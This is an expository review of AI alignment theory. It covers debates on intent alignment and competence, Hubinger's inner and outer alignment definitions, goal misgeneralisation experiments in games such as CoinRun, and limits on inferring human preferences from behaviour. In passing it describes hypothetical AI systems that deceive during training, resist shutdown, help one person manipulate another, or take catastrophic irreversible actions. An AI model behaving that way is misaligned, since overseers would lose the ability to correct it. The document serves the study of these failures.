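Shah was also willing to use the decomposition without suggesting that only motivation is urgent, although he still leaned towards that view. He thought a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. Dai replied that helping people do this is much harder than realising that one should, and that an AI can't tell which actions are irreversible in a way that matters unless it already knows something about what matters.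 For example, for someone who cares only about reducing suffering and therefore wants to stop humanity from colonising space, spending money on almost anything else may be an irreversible loss.

Shah answered that the AI would need only a sense of which actions a person would find crazy, much as most employees know what to clear with their manager. It could start with a small range of actions and widen it gradually while people worked out what they wanted. Dai doubted that people could supervise even this much, because human judgement has proved reliable only in familiar situations. A powerful AI might corrupt its user simply by asking about a situation that was too unfamiliar. To avoid this, it would have to break large decisions into questions that a person could safely answer, which would take considerable competence.

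An AI aligned with one person does not protect other people either. If Alice wants to manipulate Bob, an AI aligned with her may help her do it. Shah hoped to address such problems mainly through social means, such as persuading the people who run AI systems to be cautious. Dai asked why the same hope didn't make work on motivation less urgent, since people who could coordinate that well could also delay AI until someone had solved the motivation problem. Shah answered that AI development was already under way and hard to stop, whereas norms for using advanced AI did not exist yet and would be easier to shape.

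In the interview with Filan, Christiano treated something close to Dai's worry as a serious risk outside alignment. He guessed that the danger of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, and said this was a minority of the ways humanity might fall short of its potential. Among the other risks tied to the arrival of AI, he was most scared that humanity's long process of working out what it wants might go wrong. If machines do much of the thinking, people may come to hold views they would once have rejected. They would then be content with those views, and nobody outside could tell them to try again.

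Dai and Christiano therefore disagreed mainly about whether "alignment" should include the problem, and less about whether the problem is real. Calling it a problem of competence does not mean that general progress in AI will solve it. Dai expected AI to speed up the invention of new technologies more than the understanding needed to use them safely. An AI could then become far more capable overall while its users became less able to cope with what it offered them.

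### The imitation and the oracle

Dai also objected that developers cannot solve motivation and competence separately and then combine the solutions. Definition–optimization allows this, at least on paper, because developers who have the right utility function can plug it into increasingly powerful maximisers. A solution to the motivation problem may not include any part that can be reused in this way. For example, developers might build a perfect imitation of a person who sincerely wants to help the principal. It would have good motives but only that person's competence, and there is no clear way to transfer those motives to a more capable machine.

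They could instead let the imitation consult a superintelligent oracle. Suppose the imitation is not very careful and asks something that causes the oracle to pursue a hostile goal and destroy the world. Dai asked whether this would be a failure of motivation, competence or both.

Shah called this pretty clearly a failure of competence, because the imitation did not want to destroy the world and did not predict that its question would do so. He accepted Dai's general point as a drawback of the decomposition. He hoped to solve motivation and leave competence for later, because he thought that would solve most of the problem.

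Dai replied that motivation seemed to have failed too, because once the oracle turned hostile, the system as a whole was no longer trying to do what the principal wanted. If safety researchers had worked out beforehand which questions were safe to ask, Dai thought it would be very odd to say that they had contributed nothing to alignment.

Shah considered the imitation aligned and said that a list of safe questions would have made it more competent. He preferred not to apply the decomposition to the combined system because it had no single motivation. If pressed, he would say that it failed on motivation.

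Dai pointed out that this would cause trouble for Christiano's own research. In one of Christiano's proposals, a person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of themselves, and those copies can consult further copies. Nobody can say whether this system is aligned unless they can say what a system with several agents is trying to do.

Christiano thought "trying" applies just as well to a group of agents as to one. In his view, the oracle is not aligned when a question causes it to pursue something harmful, and the combined system is not aligned when the imitation would ask such a question. He admitted that a system whose parts work against each other may be trying to do many things at once. He offered a revised definition for such systems, which requires everything the system is trying to do to be what the principal wants, but he wasn't happy with that wording either. Shah took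 back his general claim about systems with several agents and said he approximately agreed with Christiano.

The two verdicts are compatible, because Shah first judged the imitation and Christiano judged the combined system as well. The imitation makes much the same mistake as the well-meaning AI that builds an unaligned one. But the answer to Dai's question now depends on what counts as part of the agent, and incompetence in one part can leave the whole misaligned, as can happen when a company's honest but careless director hires someone dishonest.

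Dai also noticed that if a system can be aligned in one situation and not in another, it is unclear when the system itself counts as aligned. Dai suggested that it might count as aligned when people can reasonably expect to keep it out of the situations where its alignment fails. By that standard, whether an AI is aligned depends partly on how well people restrict the situations it encounters, which brings back some of the containment that Christiano had left out.

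The definition–optimization framework does not obviously handle the case any better. Shah couldn't tell whether the definition or the optimization had failed. Dai replied that systems with several agents more obviously fall outside that framework, and that this at least makes the framework conceptually clearer. Christiano agreed, but thought the AI systems people were likely to build would also fall outside it, so anyone who adopted it would be ignoring much of what they needed to study.

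### When a mistake becomes a different goal

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, doubted that anyone could say clearly enough what an AI is trying to do. Kosoy's example was inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI observes a person's behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone does not determine the reward, so the AI has to assume something about how people act on their preferences.

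Suppose a self-driving car assumes that its passenger always picks the route they like best. The passenger takes the motorway every morning out of habit, so the car concludes that they love motorways. Kosoy asked whether an AI that infers an entirely wrong reward like this is still trying to do what its user wants. If it counts as trying because it is only mistaken about what the user wants, then almost any bad goal could be excused in the same way, and "aligned" would no longer rule anything out.

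Shah replied that it depended on the details, but that the AI Kosoy described was not aligned. He acknowledged that the boundary was fuzzy, but thought it was especially clear that the AI was not corrigible, meaning it was not willing to let people correct it.

One way to defend this answer is to ask what the car would do if its passenger complained. It might take the complaint as evidence that it had misjudged the passenger, and doubt its assumption about how people choose routes. It would then be like the assistant who buys apples by mistake. But if the car had finished learning and was now maximising the reward it had inferred, the complaint would change nothing. Its goal would in practice be to drive on motorways, even though that goal began as a guess about the passenger.

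Kosoy also complained that whether an AI is aligned seems to depend on how someone interprets its algorithm, not just on the algorithm itself. Shah agreed, but said the interpreter need not be human. He thought most cases would be fairly clear to someone with all the information, and that a good interpretation could provide a lot of evidence about whether a system was safe.

Kosoy also gives a more abstract example that is harder to answer. An AI has an internal symbol defined as whatever the user truly wants, and it always chooses the action that it expects to produce the most of this. In the de dicto sense, it is about as aligned as it could be. But unless its designers build in some assumptions about what the symbol refers to, the AI could believe anything about the user's wishes and therefore do anything. Any harm it did would come from mistaken beliefs rather than bad motives. Telling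 it about the oranges would not necessarily help, because it might see no connection between what the user says and what the user truly wants. Good motives are useful only in an agent that already knows roughly what counts as evidence about its principal.

Kosoy also worried about well-meant mistakes that take the form of sophisticated plans. An AI called Alpha might come to believe it is in a simulation run by a hostile superintelligence called Beta. If the simulated user would approve some irreversible action, Alpha might take it, with catastrophic results for the real user. Shah agreed that this was possible in theory but said it would be quite surprising, especially if developers had specifically trained Alpha to accept correction. Shah said he would find it hard to call Alpha aligned if it could predict that its user would say no. Kosoy answered that Alpha might not be able to predict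 this, because it would be predicting what the simulated user would say.

Kosoy preferred to look for mathematical guarantees. Researchers would state their assumptions about the world and the user, then prove that an AI that learns in a certain way will have low expected regret if the assumptions hold. Such a proof does not need to refer to motives. Shah objected that the guarantee would depend entirely on the assumptions, the same complaint Kosoy had made about intent alignment. Kosoy replied that the proof would show whether the assumptions were sufficient, and that researchers would have to use other means, such as experiments and knowledge from other sciences, to judge whether they were realistic.

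Shah doubted that researchers could find realistic assumptions about anything as messy as the real world. He illustrated his preference for an easier, less certain approach with a puzzle in which someone will toss a fair coin 21 times and you have to say whether there were more heads or tails. You can build machine A, which is easy to make and reports each toss with a 1% chance of error. Or you can try to build machine B, which never makes a mistake, but you have only a 50% chance of finishing it in time.

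Machine A is much better. A wrong report matters only when the totals are close, so A gives the right answer about 97% of the time. If you attempt B, you have a 50% chance of being certain and otherwise have to guess, so you are right 75% of the time. Shah didn't intend the puzzle as an accurate model of the choice between the two research programmes, and it favours his side in one respect. Machine A's errors are small and independent, and few of them affect the answer, whereas the error Kosoy feared in Alpha is a single mistake that determines the whole outcome.

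## Alignment as the right objective, capability as pursuing it in new situations

When an AI system fails in a situation it wasn't trained on, it may have lost the ability to do its job, or it may be doing a different job well. Evan Hubinger based his version of the decomposition on this difference.

Suppose developers train two self-driving cars to take passengers along the coast. One learns to follow blue signs and the other learns to look for the sea. Both score equally well, because the coast road in every training town has blue signs. The developers then send the cars to Britain, where blue signs mark the motorways. The first car drives skilfully onto a motorway. The second heads for the sea but ends up in a ditch because it has never driven in fog. Neither car takes its passenger along the coast, and the developers could not have foreseen either failure from the training results.

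### Two axes of robustness

Mikulik drew this distinction in *2-D Robustness* (2019), a short note that came out of work with Hubinger, Joar Skalse and Chris van Merwijk on a longer report, *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Robustness is how well a system keeps working in situations unlike those it was trained in. Engineers usually treat it as a single quantity, which they can measure by how far performance drops. The two cars are equally bad by that measure.

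Mikulik proposed two axes instead, roughly capabilities and alignment. In a new situation, a system can break, or it can competently achieve an objective other than the one its developers trained it on. Mikulik thought the second failure was generally more dangerous, because a system that keeps its abilities might use them to stop people from shutting it down. More robustness is therefore not always better. If a system has the wrong objective, people may prefer that it become completely confused in new situations.

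The two cars don't illustrate this last point well, since ending up in a ditch is worse than ending up on a motorway. Mikulik's ranking of the two failures depends on the agent being capable enough to resist correction, and a car that follows blue signs can't resist it.

Mikulik admitted that there was no obvious way to measure the two axes. A commenter, William_S, suggested a method for capability. Researchers would infer a reward function from what the system does in the new situation, train a fresh system until it scored equally well on that function, and count the training steps. If the fresh system needed many steps to match the car on the motorway, the car had kept a lot of skill. The method works only if researchers can infer the right reward function.

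### Hubinger's definitions

In November 2020 Hubinger published a set of definitions because people were using "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" in conflicting ways. The base objective is the one developers train a system on, such as a reward for taking the coast road. The behavioural objective is the one the system appears to be optimising, judging by its behaviour. Hubinger formally defines this as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from unlimited data.

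Some trained systems may also be mesa-optimisers, meaning that they run their own search for actions that score well on some objective, called the mesa-objective. *Inner Alignment*, an introduction for beginners, gives the example of a system trained to find the shortest path through a maze. The system might instead repeatedly search for the shortest path to the next red door. Hubinger reserves the term "mesa-optimiser" for systems that run a search, so he would probably not apply it to a collection of rules of thumb unless the rules guided some kind of planning.

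Hubinger calls an agent robust if it performs well on its base objective even in situations unlike its training. The table states his six other definitions in plain words and gives an example of how a car, or the objective its developers train it on, could fail to meet each one.

| Term | What it requires | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Impact alignment | The agent does nothing that people would judge bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic | The car runs over a cyclist |
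| Intent alignment | The best possible pursuit of the agent's behavioural objective would be impact aligned | The car behaves as if nothing mattered except arriving early |
| Capability robustness | The agent does well by its behavioural objective even in situations unlike its training | The car heads for the sea but can't cope with fog |
| Objective robustness | The best possible pursuit of the behavioural objective would be acceptable by the standard of the base objective | The car follows blue signs onto a motorway |
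| Outer alignment | Every system that did perfectly on the training objective, with perfect training and unlimited data, would be intent aligned | The developers reward speed and nothing else |
| Inner alignment | The best possible pursuit of a mesa-optimiser's mesa-objective would be acceptable by the standard of the base objective | The car's planner searches for the route with the most blue signs |

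Training a system to maximise paperclips is a failure of outer alignment, because more data would not make maximising paperclips a good objective. Hubinger also classes deception as a problem with the objective. A system that behaves well in training so that it can do something else later is skilled enough but is trying to do the wrong thing. If such a system runs its own search, the failure is in inner alignment.

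He connects the terms with three implications:

inner alignment → objective robustness

outer alignment + objective robustness → intent alignment

intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment

His reasons are informal. If a system searches for actions that serve its mesa-objective, its behaviour should reveal that objective, so if the mesa-objective is acceptable, the behavioural objective should be too. If the training objective also measures what people care about, people can accept a behavioural objective that agrees with it. An agent that pursues such an objective effectively, even in unfamiliar conditions, will do nothing people would judge bad.

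The third implication is the two-part decomposition of control that Sourbut and colleagues cite, into alignment (having the right objective) and capability (being able to pursue it in new situations). Outer and inner alignment both belong to the first part. A car could have both and still end up in a ditch because it lacked the capability to pursue its objective in a new situation.

### Chess and tea

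Hubinger first wrote that an agent is intent aligned if its behavioural objective is "aligned with humans". One commenter pointed out that he had defined what it means for an agent to be aligned with humans, but not what it means for an objective. If an aligned objective were just one that causes no harm when an agent pursues it well, the same objective could count as aligned in one agent and misaligned in another, depending on how capable each was. For example, a weak robot whose objective is to beat you at chess concentrates on making good moves, but a stronger robot with the same objective might work out how to drug your tea.

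The commenter suspected that people often have a stricter test in mind, in which an objective is aligned only if no agent would do harm by pursuing it, no matter how powerful the agent is or what opportunities it has. Hubinger changed his definition to refer to outer alignment. The commenter then noticed that the definitions of the two terms were now circular, so Hubinger changed his again to refer to the optimal policy for the behavioural objective. The weak robot is harmless only because it isn't clever enough. Under the final definition, neither robot is intent aligned, because the best policy for winning at chess might well include the tea.

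The weak robot shows that an agent can behave acceptably without intent alignment. Capability robustness isn't necessary either, since a robot that freezes in unfamiliar rooms won't drug anyone in them. Hubinger claims that intent alignment and capability robustness are together enough for acceptable behaviour, but he says that his arrows do not necessarily run backwards, so he does not claim that either is required.

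Many systems that nobody fears also fail the strict test. The best possible way to keep a room at 20 degrees might include preventing anyone from opening a window, but a thermostat will never do that. A failure of intent alignment in Hubinger's sense is therefore a warning about what would happen if the system became much more capable, and we may learn little from it about the system as it is.

### The well-meaning researcher

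In a review of Hubinger's post, Vanessa Kosoy tested the third implication on the example of a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. The researcher seems to be intent aligned, because their behaviour shows a good objective, yet the result is a catastrophe. If the implication is true, the researcher must lack capability robustness, but Kosoy could not see in what sense they did.

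One could answer that the researcher did very badly by their own objective on the one occasion that mattered most. But this makes "capability robust" mean something close to "never makes a catastrophic mistake", so the implication becomes true almost by definition. The implication would then give developers little help in deciding whether an agent is safe, because they would have to rule out catastrophic mistakes before calling the agent capability robust.

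If "performs well" means performing well on average, the implication is false. A car might give its passengers what they want on 9,999 drives out of 10,000 and kill a pedestrian on the other. Its average performance would be excellent by its own objective, and that objective may be a good one. Intent alignment guarantees only that an agent that made no mistakes would be acceptable, and a few mistakes can do great harm. The second implication has the same gap. Outer alignment concerns systems that do perfectly on the training objective, while objective robustness requires only that the behavioural objective be acceptable by the training objective's standard.

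Kosoy also asked which new situations an agent has to handle. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method does better than every other across all possible environments, so an agent can't do too well in unfamiliar situations unless something limits what they can be. A car trained on dry roads might cope with rain, but it can't prepare for a country where every traffic rule is different. Kosoy guessed that a capability-robust agent either keeps learning after training or notices that its surroundings are unfamiliar and fails gracefully. Hubinger's definition does not require either.

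### Where outer alignment breaks down

Other commenters raised a difficulty with outer alignment. A system that has memorised the right answer to every training example gets a perfect score, but it may not have good intentions. If memorising counted as optimal performance, no training objective could be outer aligned.

Hubinger answered that by perfect training he meant perfect performance on every input the system is ever given, including after training, which a system that had only memorised its training data would not achieve. He conceded that this becomes tricky after training. The original reward function might have no clear value in some parts of the world, though he did not think that changes in the world were a problem in themselves. For example, a reward for driving by the sea might be undefined for a car on a ferry. He thought that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept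 in such cases.

Harris thought Hubinger should have treated the human who designs the agent as the first optimiser, the agent as the second, and any further agent it builds as the third. On this view, what Hubinger calls intent alignment is just inner alignment between the researcher and the agent. Hubinger accepted this as a valid view but did not find it very helpful to think of a trained system as a subagent of gradient descent. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors, and he did not think it was trying to do anything. Harris meant his account to cover optimisers that do have aims, such as people, and it is closer to the chain of principals and agents in which sponsors hire engineers and engineers build an AI.

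The alignment researcher Alex Turner raises a more practical objection. As CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) describes it, Turner criticises a three-step plan in which developers capture what people want very closely in a training objective, train the AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that objective. He argues that every step either makes the task much harder than necessary or assumes something that developers could do without. His objection counts against treating outer and inner alignment as a list of things that developers must achieve. It is consistent with Hubinger's implications, since an AI could have an acceptable objective that matches no training objective perfectly.

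### Intent alignment in two senses

Hubinger and Christiano both use the term "intent alignment", and both intend it to exclude mistakes. Christiano defines it by what the agent is trying to do, while Hubinger infers an objective from the agent's behaviour and considers whether the best possible pursuit of that objective would be acceptable.

Christiano counts the assistant who buys apples by mistake as aligned. By Hubinger's definition, the answer depends on how much of the assistant's behaviour an observer has seen. A single trip to the shop is consistent with both the objective "get apples" and the objective "get whatever the principal likes". An observer who also saw the assistant switch to oranges after learning that the principal prefers them could rule out "get apples". Hubinger has in mind an inference from unlimited data, so he would probably also count this assistant as aligned.

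Christiano's and Hubinger's definitions of alignment can disagree about an agent that doesn't care about its principal. A car that wanted only to sit in its garage might pass Hubinger's test, as long as the best way to stay there never involved anything drastic. It would fail Christiano's because it would not be trying to do what its passenger wants. The definitions can also disagree about an agent that serves its principal at someone else's expense. An AI that helps Alice manipulate Bob is still aligned with her in Christiano's sense. It could fail Hubinger's test, which is whether "we" would judge its actions to be bad, because "we" presumably includes Bob.

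Christiano and Hubinger also define capability differently. For Christiano, it includes all the knowledge and skill that an assistant needs at any time. Hubinger's term adds the requirement that an agent do well by its own objective even when its surroundings no longer resemble those of its training.

### The coin that moved

Mikulik and Hubinger ran no experiments. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave what they describe as the first empirical demonstrations of the failure that worried Mikulik. They first called it "objective robustness failure", close to Hubinger's term, but adopted "goal misgeneralisation" at Rohin Shah's suggestion.

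They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In the original version, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced, the character starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and each level lasts at most 1,000 time steps. A computer generates each level, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few.

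Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so getting the coin and going to the end were the same task. Then they put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had kept its ability to play the game while pursuing something other than the reward.

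An agent that is running to the right sometimes picks up a coin by accident, so the number of coins it collects can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same problem, trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps and then moved the coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, 3.63 percentage points more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. The study suggests that this difference may come only from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and it kept moving right after passing it.

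When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin in the test, and randomizing more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result from its own version of the experiment, in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

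This remedy requires developers to know what to vary. If they suspect that a car is following blue signs, they can add a town with green ones, but they won't think to do this if they haven't noticed that the signs and the sea always go together.

### What the agent had learned

The agent might have been trying to go to the end of the level, or it might have been heading for the wall where the coin usually lay. To find out, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

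The training method produces an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates favoured a different goal from the one the actor pursued. They were highest at the wall, just before the agent went through. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the estimates rose near the end, but the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference.

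One trained system had therefore learned two wrong objectives, "move right" in the actor, which chooses actions, and "reach the wall" in the critic, which evaluates. Hubinger's behavioural objective would be "move right", because only the actor's choices show in behaviour. A researcher who examined the critic might have identified the objective as "reach the wall".

Other experiments in the same paper produced different wrong objectives. One agent learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. In a variation, they trained agents with the cheese somewhere in a region near the corner, and made the region larger. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location was by then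 an unreliable guide.

Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a failure depends on what the researchers wanted, since the training fit both "find yellow things" and "find lines" equally well. A reward function can be correct for every case in training without specifying what the agent should do in a new one.

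In a fourth game, an agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to collect the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it held.

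Langosco and colleagues suggest two conditions for failures like these. The training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over, and something other than the real goal must coincide with the reward in training but not afterwards. Both conditions are common outside games, but they are not sufficient. An agent is more likely to learn this substitute goal if it is simpler than the real one or gives more frequent feedback, as keys did. The paper compares this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them caring more about food and love.

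### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

To separate the two failures formally, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path. On the first, it came from an agent pursuing some reward function. On the second, it came from a "device", a policy that need not be aimed at anything. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable on the first explanation:

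*p*(path | agent) > *p*(path | device)

They tried this on a small grid with a start square and a goal square. One policy reliably went to the square where the goal had been in training, even after they moved the goal. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that this path came from a goal-directed agent, the same as for a policy that always found the real goal. Another policy had memorised a route and got stuck when they moved the start, and the method gave it a probability of about 0.07.

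The grid was small enough for the researchers to consider every accessible square as a possible goal. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impossible as environments grow, and that it is generally hard to say in advance which objectives are plausible.

Readers of *2-D Robustness* disagreed about whether alignment and capability can be separated. One asked for an example of an agent that loses its capability but keeps its objective. Another offered robots that plan by searching for movements that score well on a reward function written by their designers. In a new setting the search is often too hard, so the robot scores badly on that function. The first reader asked why one couldn't say instead that the robot had a different objective. Armstrong and Mindermann's result makes this hard to rule out from behaviour alone, since a bad planner can look like a good planner with a different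 objective. But as the second reader replied, people usually have evidence beyond behaviour. In this case they have the reward function. With a trained network they can experiment, for example by training it a little more to see whether the missing ability appears.

In his Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research, Shah welcomed Hubinger's definitions but preferred to divide the subject less. He expected performance to improve smoothly with more computing power, more data and larger models, and did not expect a "clear divide" between capability robustness and objective robustness.

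The game experiments give him some support. More varied training made agents less likely to pursue the wrong goal, and in the maze the improvement was gradual. If the same general progress fixes both failures, developers have less reason to treat them as separate problems. But the CoinRun agent played well while pursuing the wrong goal, and more training on the same levels would not have taught it that the coin was the goal. The second reader of Mikulik's note expected capability failures to disappear and alignment failures to get worse as systems grow. Experiments with small networks playing simple games can't settle which expectation is right for much larger systems.

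*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to widely deployed, general-purpose AI. It argues that two neural networks can do equally well on their training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. Standard testing is therefore not enough to show that such a system is safe. The paper uses this argument to motivate studying how training data shapes what a network learns, and does not measure how often language models go wrong in this way. In CoinRun, the researchers could expose the problem by moving one coin because they knew what the agent was supposed to pursue and what it might have learned instead. A language model answers questions on almost any subject, so no single change would test it in the same way.

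## Whether behaviour can reveal preferences and capability separately

Suppose someone knows only which road a driver takes in every situation, and wants to work out what the driver wants and how good the driver is at getting it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the usual method for inferring what the driver wants. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward.

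*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the aims of IRL from a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. They wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give machines a reward function that would help them act well. A reward function often describes a task much more briefly than a list of what to do in each situation, and it can carry over to new situations. Engineers have inferred reward functions from expert drivers and used them to guide self-driving cars in places that were new to the cars.

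The basic version of IRL assumes that the expert always chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Even then, as *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is a harmless difference of scale, and some goes away with more observation. If a driver has only chosen between the coast road and the motorway, an observer can't tell how the driver ranks the mountain road, but can find out by watching what the driver chooses when that road is open.

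Armstrong and Mindermann studied a worse ambiguity, which arises because people make mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still hands it in late. An observer who assumed that the student was rational would have to conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. Many versions of IRL allow for random errors by assuming only that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. That assumption doesn't account for the student's mistake, because people tend to underestimate how long work will take, so their errors don't cancel out.

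### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, π, so it contains all the person's skill, habits and biases:

*p*(*R*) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has to find a person's planner and reward from the person's policy, which is what the person would do in every possible situation. They make this as easy as they can by assuming that the observer knows the whole policy and how the environment works, so further observation would add nothing.

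Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes three steps:

1. Choose any policy, such as always taking the coast road.
2. Define a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns this policy.
3. Give the planner any reward function at all. It returns the chosen policy, so the policy is consistent with every reward function.

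The second half of the theorem is that if a planner can produce the observed policy, some reward function makes it do so. This is true by definition. The policy therefore rules out only planners that could not produce it under any reward function.

Here are three explanations of a driver who always takes the coast road.

| Explanation | Reward for the coast | Reward for the motorway | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
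| The driver likes the coast and chooses rationally | 1 | −1 | Takes the road with the highest reward |
| The driver hates the coast and fails perfectly at avoiding it | −1 | 1 | Takes the road with the lowest reward |
| The driver has no preference and acts from habit | 0 | 0 | Takes the coast road whatever the rewards |

If the driver works for a passenger who loves the sea, the driver is aligned and capable under the first explanation. Under the second, the driver's preferences are the exact opposite of the passenger's, and the driver is as bad as possible at pursuing them. The passenger gets the same trip either way. Even an observer who knew that the driver acted from habit could not work out the reward, because a person can like a habit, hate it or not care about it.

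This ignorance matters if an AI has to act on the driver's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017: whatever policy the AI follows, for some reward function its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. In the example, the largest possible regret is 2, the difference between a reward of 1 and a reward of −1. An AI that always takes the coast road has a regret of 2 if the driver hates the coast. If it tossed a coin instead, it would earn 0 on average, so its regret would be 1 whichever road the driver prefers, which is half the maximum.

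The general argument is similar. It uses two reward functions: the one under which a bad policy can lose the most, and the same function with all its signs reversed. Any policy's regrets under the two add up to at least that greatest loss, so at least one regret must be at least half of it. The person's behaviour is consistent with both reward functions, so no policy, including doing nothing, is guaranteed to avoid a regret that large. This result concerns the worst case, not how likely it is.

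One conference reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought little in this part was new, because Everitt and colleagues had already proved much the same thing about rewards that an AI observes through a faulty channel. The reviewer advised Armstrong and Mindermann to put more emphasis on their second result, about simplicity.

### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, doesn't rule out a driver who is trying to avoid the coast and failing perfectly. That explanation seems contrived, and scientists usually use the rule to reject contrived explanations.

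Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a short program can print them. A million random digits have high complexity because the program has to contain nearly all of them. The measure depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the correct explanation of a person's behaviour is written as just "0". They therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign take very little code.

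A program that outputs a planner and a reward function needs only a short addition to output the policy, since it just has to apply one to the other. A program that outputs the policy also needs only a short addition to output a planner and a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann give three ways of doing this, which they call degenerate:

- The planner always returns the policy, and the reward is zero for everything.
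- The reward is 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Suppose the simplest pair that fits a driver's behaviour takes a program of 1,000,000 bits. If extracting the policy adds 100 bits and building a degenerate pair adds another 100, the degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,200 bits, so it is almost as simple as the simplest pair, whatever that is.

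Each degenerate pair reproduces the driver's behaviour perfectly but is useless for learning what the driver wants. The second pair implies that a driver who misreads a sign and takes the wrong road wanted to misread it. An AI that adopted this explanation would reproduce all the driver's mistakes.

A different trick works on any explanation, including the correct one. Let −*p* be the planner that does with any reward function what *p* would do with its negative. Reversing both the planner and the reward then leaves the behaviour unchanged:

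−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*) = π

Reversing both a person's preferences and how they act on them adds only two minus signs to an explanation of their behaviour. So for every explanation of what someone wants, another of about the same complexity says that they want the opposite and are correspondingly bad at getting it. An AI that chose the wrong explanation would try to bring about whatever the person liked least.

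Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable explanation, one that matches human judgements about rationality, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Their arguments for this are informal. A reasonable planner has to specify the details of human biases, such as how strong each one is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs don't need this detail, because they imply that people either never make mistakes or always do. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and the same person may give different answers at different times. A reasonable explanation must therefore contain information that isn't in the behaviour.

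Other measures of simplicity also fail to rule out the degenerate pairs. Adding the program's running time to its length leaves the habit explanation among the simplest, because repeating a policy is quick. Requiring only the planner or only the reward to be simple fails too, since each degenerate pair has at least one very simple half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still allow pairs that combine one degenerate explanation in some situations with a different one in the rest.

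### The assumptions an observer has to add

People constantly judge what others want and when others have made a mistake, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they are about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that a description of how things are can't establish how they ought to be without a further premise.

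Suppose a driver joins the motorway, swears and turns round at the next exit. Most people would say that the driver had taken a wrong turning. This behaviour is good evidence of a mistake if the observer assumes that people who swear and reverse what they have just done usually regret it. Without that assumption, the swearing and turning round are just more behaviour to explain, and they also fit a driver who enjoys swearing and short trips on the motorway.

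A wrong normative assumption may be worse than admitting ignorance. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that attributes the student's late nights to a bias towards immediate pleasure and concludes that the student enjoys writing until dawn. It might then delete the unfinished paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

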